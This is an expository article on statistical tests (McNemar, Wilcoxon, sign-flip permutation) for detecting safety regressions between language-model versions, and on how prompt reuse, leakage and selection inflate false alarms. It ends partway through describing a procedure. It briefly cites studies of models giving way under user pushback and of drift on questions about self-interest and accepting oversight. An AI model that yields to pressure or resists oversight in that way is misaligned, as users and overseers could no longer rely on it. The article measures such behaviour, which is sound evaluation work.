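# Permutation and rank tests for safety regressions between model versions when benchmark prompts are reused or leaked

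## How two model versions are compared on the same safety prompts

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. Developers use such benchmarks to measure how often, and how badly, a language model causes or assists harm, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon or encouraging someone to hurt themselves. Before releasing a new version, a developer often runs it and its predecessor on the same prompts. The new version has a safety regression if it behaves less safely than the old one on the kind of requests the benchmark represents. But scores also vary because models answer with some randomness and graders make mistakes, so a slightly worse score may not indicate a regression. Permutation tests and rank tests are a standard way to distinguish a regression from this variation. Under certain conditions, they guarantee a limit on the rate of false alarms.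 It is less clear how much of that guarantee remains when developers reuse the same prompts for many releases, or when some of the prompts have leaked into a model's training data.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a model described as "safer than its predecessor" is one that scored better on a set of tests somebody built. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, makes many such comparisons, listing GPT-6 Astra's scores beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same evaluation sets. OpenAI warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change, which is a good reason to retest the old model.

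Astra did as well as Sol or better on most of these sets. One exception was the hate category in a set of disallowed requests that combine text with an image. OpenAI says this regression "is not statistically significant" but gives no p-value and doesn't name a test. The card does give 95% confidence intervals for a set of known jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). An appendix compares a sibling model, GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that the safety score on cybersecurity chats fell from 0.983 to 0.957. OpenAI calls this and a similar drop in another model "modest regressions" and gives neither a test nor the number of chats beside the scores.

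### The table behind the comparison

The raw data for each comparison is a table with one row per item, where an item is a benchmark prompt and its scoring rule. One column holds the old version's harm score and another holds the new version's. The score may be pass/fail, with 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, or a grade on a scale such as 0 to 100. The paired difference, D, is the new score minus the old score, so a positive D means the new version did worse on that item.

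With pass/fail scores, D can only be +1, 0 or −1. The number of items that only the new version fails (newly unsafe) is b, and the number that only the old version fails (newly safe) is c. These b + c items are called discordant. The remaining items, which both versions pass or both fail, favour neither version.

### Three tests on eight items

A test starts from a null hypothesis, roughly that the versions do not differ. The p-value is the probability that, under this hypothesis, chance alone would produce a result at least as bad as the observed one. The invented table below shows eight items with harm grades from 0 to 100, where a grade of 50 or more counts as unsafe.

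| Item | Old version | New version | D | Rank of size | Pass/fail result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 70 | +55 | 8 | newly unsafe |
| 2 | 30 | 71 | +41 | 7 | newly unsafe |
| 3 | 60 | 93 | +33 | 6 | both unsafe |
| 4 | 40 | 65 | +25 | 5 | newly unsafe |
| 5 | 38 | 56 | +18 | 4 | newly unsafe |
| 6 | 10 | 17 | +7 | 2 | both safe |
| 7 | 24 | 20 | −4 | 1 | both safe |
| 8 | 55 | 43 | −12 | 3 | newly safe |

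The exact McNemar test, also called the paired sign test, uses only the discordant items and treats each as a fair coin toss. Here b = 4 and c = 1, so there are five tosses, with 32 equally likely outcomes. Five outcomes have exactly four heads and one has five, so the chance of four or more heads is 6/32, or about 0.19, which is weak evidence of a regression.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses only the order of the differences' sizes. It ranks the sizes from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the negative differences, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 out of a total of 36. If the versions were alike, each rank would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Seven of these patterns have a negative rank sum of 4 or less: no negative ranks, 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone, 1 and 2, and 1 and 3. The p-value is therefore 7/256 = 0.027.

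The sign-flip permutation test uses the sizes of the differences rather than their ranks. Swapping the labels "old" and "new" on an item turns its D into −D. The test compares the observed mean difference, 163/8 or about 20.4, with the mean under each of the 256 possible patterns of swaps. A pattern reaches 20.4 only if its negative differences add up to 16 points or less. The possible sets of negatives are none, 4, 7, 12, 4 with 7, and 4 with 12, so p = 6/256 = 0.023. The Wilcoxon test also counts the pattern where only item 5 is negative, because that item's rank of 4 ties the observed rank sum. The sign-flip test excludes this pattern because the item's difference is 18 points, which is over the 16-point limit.

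Most of the gap between 0.19 and the other two figures comes from discarded information. The cut at 50 leaves out item 3, where an already unsafe answer got much worse, and it treats a rise of 55 points the same as a rise of 18. Counting only the signs of all eight graded differences, six up and two down, gives a p-value of 37/256, or 0.14. Removing the cut therefore lowers the p-value only a little, and using the sizes of the differences lowers it more. This does not make the graded tests better in general, since a grade of 70 from an automatic grader may not mean much more than "unsafe".

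McNemar's test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign-flip test all swap labels, recompute a statistic and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. They differ only in the statistic, so one proof covers all three. McNemar's test uses b, Wilcoxon's uses a rank sum, and the sign-flip test uses the mean. Swapping the labels on a concordant item leaves b unchanged, so McNemar's test can ignore such items.

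### The McNemar test on real counts

Few evaluations publish b and c, but *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) does. The study ran eleven multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on three sets of harmful requests, once without tools and once with tools such as zooming or text recognition. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer was safe, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled answers. The study compares two settings of each model, not two versions, but the data have the same layout, with the no-tool setting in place of the old version.

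The closest result of the 33 they report is for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, on VLSBench, a benchmark of 2,241 image-and-text requests. The model refused 236 requests without tools that it failed to refuse with them, and 192 went the other way. So b = 236, c = 192, and there are 428 discordant items. If each were a fair coin toss, b would average 214, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 428, or 10.34. The usual approximation counts from 235.5 because b moves in whole steps:

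z = (235.5 − 214) / 10.34 = 2.08

A normal variable lands that far from its mean, in either direction, about 3.8% of the time. This matches the p = 0.038 that Takehi and colleagues give, and summing the exact binomial probabilities gives nearly the same figure. Without the half-step correction, p would be about 0.033. A test for regression counts only the harmful direction, which halves the probability to about 0.019. The evaluator has to choose between the one-sided and two-sided versions before seeing the data, because choosing afterward would make it possible to pick whichever one gets under a threshold.

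The 44 extra failures on 2,241 items amount to a rise of 2.0 percentage points, but the paper's table of failure rates shows a rise of 2.3 points, from 49.3% to 51.6%. The two tables may not cover exactly the same answers.

Sometimes the totals are enough to test for a difference, even without b and c. OpenAI simulated the work of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 matched internal coding tasks and counted flags for serious misbehaviour: 66 for the old model and 42 for the new one. If each model received at most one flag per task and k tasks were flagged for both, then b = 42 − k and c = 66 − k. The difference is always 24, but the number of discordant tasks shrinks as k grows, so the evidence is weakest when k is zero. Even then, the two-sided p-value is about 0.03, so if the coin-toss model is right, the improvement would pass a 5% threshold however the flags overlap.

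That argument does not work for the drop from 0.983 to 0.957 on cybersecurity chats. If the scores were pass/fail and the set had 200 items, the drop would be about five extra failures. The one-sided p would be 0.03 if five items became unsafe and none became safe, but 0.21 if fifteen became unsafe and ten became safe, and a reader cannot tell from the card which of these happened.

### What the tests promise

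An evaluator picks a threshold in advance, commonly 5%, and reports a regression when p is at or below it. The nominal error rate is the test's stated probability, at that threshold, of a false alarm, meaning a reported regression that does not exist. The actual rate can be lower, which is harmless. For example, with five discordant items, the McNemar test reaches 5% only when all five are newly unsafe, which happens 3.1% of the time if each item is equally likely to change in either direction. An actual rate above the nominal one is a problem for anyone relying on the alarm.

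The test can also miss a real regression, and the nominal error rate doesn't limit how often this happens. With only four discordant items, a one-sided test at the 5% level can never detect a regression, because even if all four are newly unsafe, p = 1/16, or about 0.06. "Not statistically significant" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of discordant items. It may mean that the versions barely differ on a large set of prompts, or that the set was too small to show much.

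The guarantee about false alarms depends on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. The paired tests need only a weaker condition, that swapping the two versions' labels on any item or group of items leaves the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged. The items need not be interchangeable with each other, so item 1 may be far more dangerous than item 6.

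Running both versions on the same prompts does not violate exchangeability, which allows any amount of dependence between the two scores for a prompt as long as the dependence is symmetric. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues that fits pass/fail scores, two results are both 0 with probability 1/8, both 1 with probability 1/8, and different with probability 3/8 each way. These results are strongly dependent but still exchangeable. In that example the scores tend to differ, but in practice they usually tend to agree, because a prompt that one version fails is more likely to be failed by the next. Pairing then makes the test more powerful. For the Kimi-K2.5 results, ignoring the pairing and treating the answers as two separate samples of 2,241 would raise the two-sided p-value from 0.038 to about 0.19.

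However, the way the evaluator chose the prompts can violate the condition that swapping the version labels leaves the distribution of results unchanged. OpenAI had attacker models write its fixed set of jailbreaks against earlier GPT models, and it remarks that those older models' lower refusal rates are to be expected. Because such prompts were included partly for having beaten models like the old version, swapping the labels would change the distribution even if the new version were no safer on fresh requests. This bias favors the new version, so the likely error in a regression test is a missed regression.

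### Why the p-value is valid under exchangeability

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the number of items. With n items, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose the rows in which to swap the labels. Applying each choice to the observed table gives a list of 2ⁿ tables, including the observed table itself, which results from swapping no labels. T can be any statistic chosen in advance for which larger values mean more harm from the new version. The p-value is the share of tables in the list whose T is at least as large as the observed table's T.

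Each table in the list has its own p-value, which is the fraction of the 2ⁿ tables whose T is at least as large as its own. If k tables have a p-value of α or less, then the one with the smallest T among them has a p-value of at least k/2ⁿ, because all k tables have a T at least that large. Its p-value is also at most α, so k/2ⁿ ≤ α. Therefore, no more than a fraction α of the list can have a p-value of α or less.

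So far this is counting, with no probability in it. Exchangeability supplies the rest. If swapping labels leaves the joint distribution unchanged, then, given the list, each of its tables was equally likely to be the one the evaluator observed. The chance that the observed table is among those with p ≤ α is therefore at most α. This is true for every possible list, so it is true overall:

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

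The argument works only if the list comes out the same whichever of its tables one starts from. Label swaps meet this condition because applying one pattern of swaps after another gives another pattern of swaps, and repeating a pattern undoes it. In algebraic terms, they form a subgroup of all the permutations of the scores. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, show what can happen when the condition fails. They take four independent draws from one normal distribution, so exchangeability holds, and use the sum of the first two as the statistic. They then compare it over just three hand-picked permutations that do not form a subgroup. The resulting "p-value" equals 1/3 half of the time, so a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 33% has an actual rate of 50%. An evaluator who tried only the patterns that swap exactly half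 the rows, for the sake of balance, would lose the guarantee on false alarms in the same way.

With more than a few dozen items nobody can list all the patterns; 428 discordant items have about 7 × 10¹²⁸. The usual remedy is to draw M patterns at random and compute

p = (1 + number of drawn patterns with T at least as large as observed) / (1 + M)

The two added ones represent the observed table, and including them makes the guarantee exact. Many analysts used to leave them out because they saw the random draws as an estimate of the full count. Without the ones, p can be exactly zero even when nothing has changed, and Angelopoulos and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Phipson and Smyth with pointing out how badly this can inflate the false-alarm rate. With the ones included, the smallest possible p-value from 999 draws is 0.001.

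### Three null hypotheses

"The two versions do not differ" can mean at least three things, and a small p-value does not count equally against all of them.

The itemwise null is the strictest. Under it, the old and new versions have the same probability of each possible score on every prompt. If each answer is an independent draw and the grader does not know which version it is grading, this hypothesis implies exchangeability, and the proof applies without further conditions.

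The benchmark-average null allows the versions to differ on single items as long as the differences cancel. If δᵢ is the new version's expected harm score on item i minus the old version's, the null is that δ₁ + … + δₙ = 0 over these particular n items. For example, a new version that has become stricter about weapons and laxer about medicines by equal amounts satisfies this null but violates the itemwise null.

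The population-average null hypothesis is that δ averages zero over the whole population of requests from which the benchmark is sampled, including requests not in the benchmark. A safety regression, as defined at the start, is a violation of this hypothesis in the harmful direction.

The Kimi-K2.5 counts show how much these null hypotheses can differ. Takehi and colleagues ran their open-weight models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, so a second run should give nearly the same answers, and chance hardly affects a given item's scores. If we accept the judge's verdicts, the benchmark-average null is false because the model failed on 44 more of these items with tools than without. The itemwise null is false if even one item is discordant. The figure 0.038 is useful only if the 2,241 requests are treated as a sample from a larger population, so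 it concerns the population-average null.

With pass/fail scores, if the items are independent draws from the population and the two versions have equal failure rates there, a newly unsafe item is as likely as a newly safe one, as McNemar's test assumes. With graded scores, many small worsenings can balance a few large improvements, so the average difference is zero but swapping the version labels still changes the distribution. Items written from one template are not independent draws under either kind of scoring.

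Read literally, Anthropic's description of "safer" as a better score on a set of tests refers to the average on the benchmark, but users send requests from the wider population of similar prompts. If a version was trained on the benchmark's prompts, its average on the benchmark can improve while its average on the population gets worse.

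## The view that the paired test is sound as it stands

On this view, the paired test needs no repair when prompts are reused or leaked, because both versions answer the same items and whatever affects both alike cancels in the comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) make the fullest statistical case for the test in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They study whether a change that makes a model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. Their benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, not safe or unsafe, but the arithmetic is the same, with b counting the items that only the changed model gets wrong.

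Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already advised evaluators to compare models by their paired differences on each question instead of by their overall scores. Kübler and colleagues add an exact one-sided test, a formula for its power, and experiments that include models whose quality could not have changed.

### Why only discordant items matter

Suppose an evaluator draws an item at random from the population of requests that the benchmark represents. Let u be the probability that only the new version fails it, s the probability that only the old version fails it, and f the probability that both fail. The new version's failure rate is f + u and the old version's is f + s, so the difference between them is

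δ = (f + u) − (f + s) = u − s

Items that both versions fail add equally to the two failure rates, and items that both pass add to neither, so the rates are equal exactly when u = s. Among discordant items, the share that are newly unsafe is q = u/(u + s), which is 1/2 when the rates are equal and more than 1/2 when the new version is worse.

If the items are independent draws from the population, the discordant ones behave like separate tosses of a coin that comes up "newly unsafe" with probability q. So when there are m = b + c discordant items, b has a binomial distribution with m tosses and probability q. Under the null hypothesis q is 1/2, and the one-sided p-value is the chance of b or more heads:

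p = [C(m, b) + C(m, b + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2ᵐ

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. The formula is exact, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how hard the items are or how often either version fails.

The false-alarm rate therefore cannot exceed the nominal rate, and on small benchmarks it is usually well below it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the two-sided test's false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, it averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They regard this as a fault, because a test with an unnecessarily low false-alarm rate also misses more real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the one-sided p-value. In the eight-item example above, that would lower p from 6/32 to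 3.5/32, or about 0.11. The mid-p version does not guarantee a false-alarm rate at or below the nominal rate, but the rate stayed under 5% in all 9,595 scenarios.

A defender of the test can point out that its derivation does not depend on how often the developer has used the items. The chance of at least one false alarm does grow over many releases, but that is a reason to change the threshold rather than reject the test. If both versions have memorised the safe response to a leaked prompt, both pass it, and the item counts toward neither b nor c. A benchmark full of such items would miss many regressions, but it would not produce extra false alarms. This argument assumes the leak reached both versions equally.

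### How much pairing helps

Since D² is 1 on a discordant item and 0 on any other, its average is r = u + s, the discordance rate. The variance of D is r − δ², which is r when the versions have equal failure rates. The mean difference over n items then has a standard error of √(r/n).

An evaluator who treated the two scores as independent would instead add their variances. If each version fails a fraction g of the items, this gives a standard error of √(2g(1 − g)/n). Kübler and colleagues take g = 50% and r = 10% as typical of a compressed model and its original. The variance is then 0.5/n by the independent formula and 0.1/n by the paired one, so ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The evaluator would need five times as many items to make up for this.

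Pairing helps more when the two models are more alike. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals and found a median discordance rate of 12%. Pairing cut the number of items needed by a factor of 4.2, which corresponds to a 2.0-fold difference in error. For models that differ more, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. The independent formula then overstates the error only 1.4-fold. The Kimi-K2.5 counts in the previous section give a factor of 1.6. For a new release with substantial new training, the factor is probably closer to 1.4 or 1.6 than to 2.2.

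### Power, and the items that never flip

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a regression that is really there. For a test at the 5% level, Kübler and colleagues give the large-sample formula

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(n/r))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Everything depends on δ√(n/r), the size of the regression divided by its standard error. For example, if the failure rate rises by 2 percentage points on a 500-item benchmark, the test has a 64% chance of detecting it when 5% of items are discordant, but only 41% when 10% are. Extra disagreement in both directions adds noise and hides the same net change.

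A small overall difference can also be lopsided among the discordant items when there are few of them. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give way when users push back. In one model, two kinds of pushback had success rates less than a percentage point apart. But on the questions where only one of the two worked, the odds ratio was 0.30, meaning that one kind succeeded about three times for every ten times the other did.

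The power formula also shows that concordant items, which have the same outcome under both model versions, add no power. Removing them all shrinks the benchmark from n items to nr, raises the difference from δ to δ/r, and makes the discordance rate 1. The ratio becomes (δ/r)√(nr), which equals the original δ√(n/r).

Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, with some randomness in its answers. They then dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which left 6,807 (they report dropping 5,604, which would leave 6,428). The remaining set kept 86% of the discordant items for a 4-bit version of the model and 89% for a version with an 8-bit cache.

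This shortcut is riskier for safety. A prompt that the old version refused in all ten runs would be among the first dropped, yet a retrained version might answer it, which is the kind of failure that is most important for a regression test to catch. Dropping items avoids reducing the test's power only if both versions agree on them, and ten runs of the old version cannot establish that.

### Experiments on 25,282 items

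The main experiments used six capability benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. Kübler and colleagues first made four changes to Llama-3.1 8B that in theory should not degrade it: they reran the same command, switched to different serving software, used one graphics processor instead of eight, and moved to an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items still flipped between right and wrong. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different result, which can change the word the model picks. In the plain rerun, 163 answers became wrong and 168 became right. The tests flagged none of the four changes, and the smallest p-value was 0.56.

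Four comparisons without an alarm are weak evidence about a 5% error rate, because the same result would occur about a quarter of the time if the true rate were 30%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran a larger check on safety questions, sampling 40 model configurations twice each and computing a 95% interval for the paired difference between the two samples. The interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases on questions about self-interest, 1 of 40 on accepting human oversight, and none of 40 on harmful requests. That is 3 of 120 in total, compared with the 6 expected at a 5% error rate. Kaplan's intervals come from resampling whole questions, not from McNemar's test, but they support the same point about paired comparisons. Small question sets make these comparisons less sensitive. With only 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably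 detect only shifts of 11 to 23 percentage points.

Kübler and colleagues then tested changes that can degrade a model. One stores the model's cache, its intermediate results for the text so far, in 8 bits per number instead of 16. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, from 42.43% to 41.65%. With 1,241 answers newly wrong and 1,042 newly right, the paired test gives p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Treating the two scores as independent would give p ≈ 0.04.

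Two rules of thumb from a 2024 paper by Dutta and colleagues do worse here. One ignores accuracy losses of up to 2 points, so it would miss the damage from the 8-bit cache. The other flags any model in which at least 5% of answers flip. It would catch the damage, but it would also flag another 8-bit version of the model, in which 8.7% of answers flipped almost evenly (1,095 one way and 1,106 the other). The McNemar test did not flag that version. However, Singh points out in reply to Kübler and colleagues that a non-significant result is not evidence that two models are equivalent.

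The test is this sensitive largely because the suite is large. With 1,000 items and the same discordance rate, the power formula gives only a 21% chance of detecting a drop of 0.79 points.

### Combining several benchmarks

A developer with several benchmarks may want one decision from all of them. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to get it:

- The pooled test adds up b and c over all the benchmarks and runs a single McNemar test.
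- The largest-drop test computes (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It then compares this with the largest value in simulations that toss a fair coin for every discordant item.
- Fisher's method computes a p-value for each benchmark, adds up −2 ln p, and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was the most powerful when every benchmark got slightly worse, and the largest-drop test was the most powerful when only one did. Fisher's method came in between. In safety evaluation, the largest-drop test is suited to detecting damage to a single category, such as the hate category in OpenAI's system card. Unlike the pooled result, its result depends on how the evaluator groups the items, so the evaluator has to choose the categories before seeing the data.

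The three methods can give very different results. Kübler and colleagues' w8a16 version stores the model's weights in 8 bits and keeps the rest of the computation in 16 bits. The p-values below follow from their counts.

| Benchmark | Newly wrong (b) | Newly right (c) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 79 | 83 | 0.65 |
| GPQA | 17 | 4 | 0.004 |
| IFEval | 30 | 26 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 303 | 270 | 0.09 |
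| MMLU-Pro | 138 | 163 | 0.93 |
| MuSR | 10 | 3 | 0.05 |
| All six | 577 | 549 | 0.21 |

The pooled test gives p = 0.21, because more than a thousand other discordant items dilute the results on GPQA and MuSR. The largest-drop test picks out GPQA, with a p-value that rises from 0.004 to 0.014 after allowing for the six chances to find such an imbalance, still under 5%. Fisher's method gives p = 0.013.

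Kübler and colleagues propose reporting a degradation if any of the three results is below the threshold. One method can raise an alarm when another does not, as happened with w8a16, so this rule can produce more false alarms than any single method. Its false-alarm rate is only guaranteed to be at most 15%, three times the nominal 5%, though the actual rate is usually lower because the three results are correlated. A developer who wants a guaranteed 5% can choose one method in advance, or require the smallest of the three p-values to be at most 1.67%.

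That stricter rule would still flag w8a16. It would not flag the 8-bit cache on the larger Llama-3.3 70B, since accuracy fell by 0.29 points and the smallest p-value was 0.025. The paper bases its headline claim that the tests can confidently detect drops of 0.3% on this result, so the claim is less well supported than it sounds.

The program for the largest-drop test also fails to add one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, the correction described earlier, and the paper reports some of the test's p-values as exactly zero. In *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) estimate that this omission understates p by about one divided by the number of random draws. That makes no practical difference for the badly damaged models that received those zeros.

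### Graded scores and repeated runs

For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues use the sign-flip permutation test, this time adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value. On pass/fail data, it gives almost the same result as McNemar's test. In one simulated comparison, the pooled p-values were 0.2192 and 0.2201. On graded data, it can be much more sensitive. They tested a 4-bit Llama-3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored its answers by how closely their wording matched the reference answers. The permutation test gave p = 0.00001, while McNemar's test gave p = 0.042 after the scores were converted to pass/fail at a threshold of 0.5.

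The permutation test also handles repeated runs. Suppose an evaluator runs two models, whose answers never change between runs, ten times each on the eight items in the earlier table. Counting every run separately would turn four newly unsafe items and one newly safe item into forty and ten, and the p-value would fall from 0.19 to 0.00001 even though the reruns add no information. The instructions for the group's software, Amazon Science's *LLM Accuracy Stats*, therefore tell users to average the runs for each item first, and they recommend the permutation version for general use.

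Kübler and colleagues write that the permutation test controls false alarms at any sample size if the two models perform equally well. As explained earlier, equal performance is enough for pass/fail scores on independent items but not for graded scores.

These methods are becoming available in ordinary software. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that reads the output of two common evaluation programs and runs a sign-flip test in one line of code. The library tries every sign pattern for up to 12 items and a random sample of patterns for more. For pass/fail data it also offers McNemar's test, exact below 25 discordant items and approximate above. Chandrahas checked the routines against an established statistics package and against full enumeration. These checks show that the arithmetic is right, but the evaluator still has to judge whether the versions and items meet the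 test's conditions.

### How a new release differs from these experiments

Kübler and colleagues measured capability, which can stay nearly the same while safety gets worse. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a study of compressed models on medical questions, reports that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7% on a multiple-choice exam, the smallest loss of any model tested. Its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%, the largest drop of any model. The paired test works equally well on either kind of item, but finding no regression on capability items provides little evidence about safety.

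The bigger difference is that almost all of the Amazon comparisons set a trained model against a compressed or differently served copy of itself, so any benchmark item that had leaked into the training data had leaked into both. A new release has usually had further training, possibly on data that contains the benchmark. If only the new version has learned the safe answers to some items, b shrinks or c grows, and the test can miss a regression on fresh requests. The test can also show a regression that exists only on the benchmark, if only the old version has learned those answers.

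The lossless reruns were also an easy case because they kept the same model and so, apart from rounding effects, satisfied the itemwise null. Two releases with equal average safety will normally differ on many individual prompts, so for them the coin-toss model relies on the assumption that the items are independent draws from a population.

Safety teams often write several items from one scenario, which breaks the assumption that items are independent. Ten variants of one jailbreak may all change outcome together, and the McNemar test would count them as ten separate results.

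## The view that repeated reuse needs a stricter threshold

Supporters of this view accept that the paired test is valid for a single comparison on fresh items, but object that developers keep the same items for many releases, so a 5% threshold no longer limits false alarms to 5%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which reuse causes errors, none of which requires a leak. Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. Choosing a version because it scored well on the items means that its score overstates its performance. And when developers respond to earlier results, later versions come to depend on the items even if nobody trains on them.

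### Many releases

If a developer runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and no version is ever less safe than the one before, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Tests on successive releases are not quite independent, because each version is compared first with its predecessor and then with its successor. A version whose harm score is high by chance may cause a false alarm in the first comparison, but it makes one less likely in the second. This raises the chance of at least one false alarm across the ten tests slightly above 40%, though it cannot exceed 50%, the sum of their individual false-alarm rates.

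The number of tests grows quickly when the developer also checks categories of harm separately. Ten categories and ten releases make 100 tests. If the tests were independent and each used a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.4%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must reach 0.5% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold also misses more regressions. With 100 discordant items, 59 have to be newly unsafe to reach the 5% level and 64 to reach 0.5%.

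Whether the correction is worth this drawback depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. If the developer cancels the release, a 40% chance of at least one needless cancellation in ten releases is high. If the developer only runs a second test on new prompts, it may be reasonable to keep the 5% threshold and accept a few extra reruns.

### When the old version was the luckiest candidate

Suppose a developer trained ten equally safe candidates for the last release, ran them all on the benchmark and released the one with the lowest harm score. If the next version is just as safe as those candidates, an ordinary 5% test will report a regression about 25% of the time.

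Each candidate's luck on the benchmark has two parts. One comes from the choice of items, which may be easier or harder than the population, and it cancels in any comparison because it affects all candidates alike. The other is specific to the candidate, and we assume it is normal and independent across the candidates and the new version, with the same standard deviation σ for all of them.

Let M be the luck of the released candidate in units of σ, counted as positive when it lowers the harm score. M is the largest of ten independent standard normal values, which has a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59. Let Z be the new version's luck, counted as positive when it raises the harm score, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The new version then scores worse by σ(M + Z). The test makes no allowance for the selection, so it uses the usual standard error of √2 σ and raises an alarm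 when

M + Z > 1.645 × √2 = 2.33

The sum M + Z has a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of √(0.59² + 1²) = 1.16. The limit of 2.33 is therefore 0.68 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds that point about 25% of the time. With four candidates instead of ten, the same calculation gives 14%, and with a hundred it gives 57%.

A stricter threshold solves this problem if the developer knows how many candidates there were. For ten candidates, a threshold of about 0.7% brings the false-alarm rate back to 5%. The Bonferroni threshold of 0.5% also keeps the rate at or below 5%, and it doesn't require normally distributed scores, because it covers a comparison of the new version with any of the ten.

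Assuming independent luck is probably too pessimistic for real releases, because a new version built from the old one may inherit some of its luck. If the correlation between the two versions' own parts of that luck is 0.5, the false-alarm rate falls from 25% to about 17%.

Selection can also hide regressions. In an earlier example with 500 items, 5% of them discordant, the test had a 64% chance of detecting a 2-point rise in the failure rate. If the developer picks the new version as the best of ten equally bad candidates on those same items, it looks about 1.1 points safer than it is, and the chance of detection falls to about 19%. When the developer selects both versions this way, the two biases cancel on average, and the false-alarm rate drops below 1%.

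Selection inflates top scores on public leaderboards by a measurable amount. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. They compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and estimated that luck accounted for about 0.9 points of the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the benchmark private does not remove this bias, because it comes from sampling noise.

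Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a process closer to a series of releases. In each round, small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions, and the best version replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 unused items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

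Hu and Tang also describe a problem they call lock-in. Every later candidate is compared with the current version's lucky score, so an equally good candidate looks worse. In a search for improvements, this may block some real improvements, although their experiments did not establish how many. In a test for regressions, the same bias would cause false alarms. They found a check that took fairly little computation, which was to score the first and latest instructions on 64 items that had played no part in selection. In the 16-item runs, this cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

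### When earlier results shape later versions

The corrections so far assume that the evaluator could have listed all the comparisons before seeing any results. That is impossible when a developer uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Suppose a developer tries a new refusal policy, sees the harm score fall, keeps the policy, and then tries a variation on it. The developer tried the variation only because the earlier policy did well on these particular items, which may have been partly luck. The new version therefore depends partly on those items, and the usual proof no longer applies to a test on them.

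One solution is to give the developer only a yes or no after each test. The developer can then react in only a limited number of ways, and the evaluator can correct for all of them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to medical software, describing the possible updates as a tree that branches after each decision. Ten rounds give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible comparisons, although the developer will carry out only ten of them. A Bonferroni correction for the whole tree lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.005%.

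Feng and colleagues regard that as wasteful, so they recycle the error budget. When a test approves an update, the share of the 5% assigned to that test moves to later tests. A developer who expects every update to pass can put the whole 5% on the first test and carry it forward after each approval, so that each update faces a 5% threshold until one fails. Approval in their procedure means that the update has been shown to be acceptable, so recycling benefits a developer whose updates keep passing.

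### How REUSE works

Sun and colleagues' procedure, REUSE, applies the same idea to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Its aim is that, with probability at least 95%, every modification it accepts over the entire run is a real improvement. It works as follows:

1. Before the process starts, the evaluator draws n items from the population and hides them from the developer.
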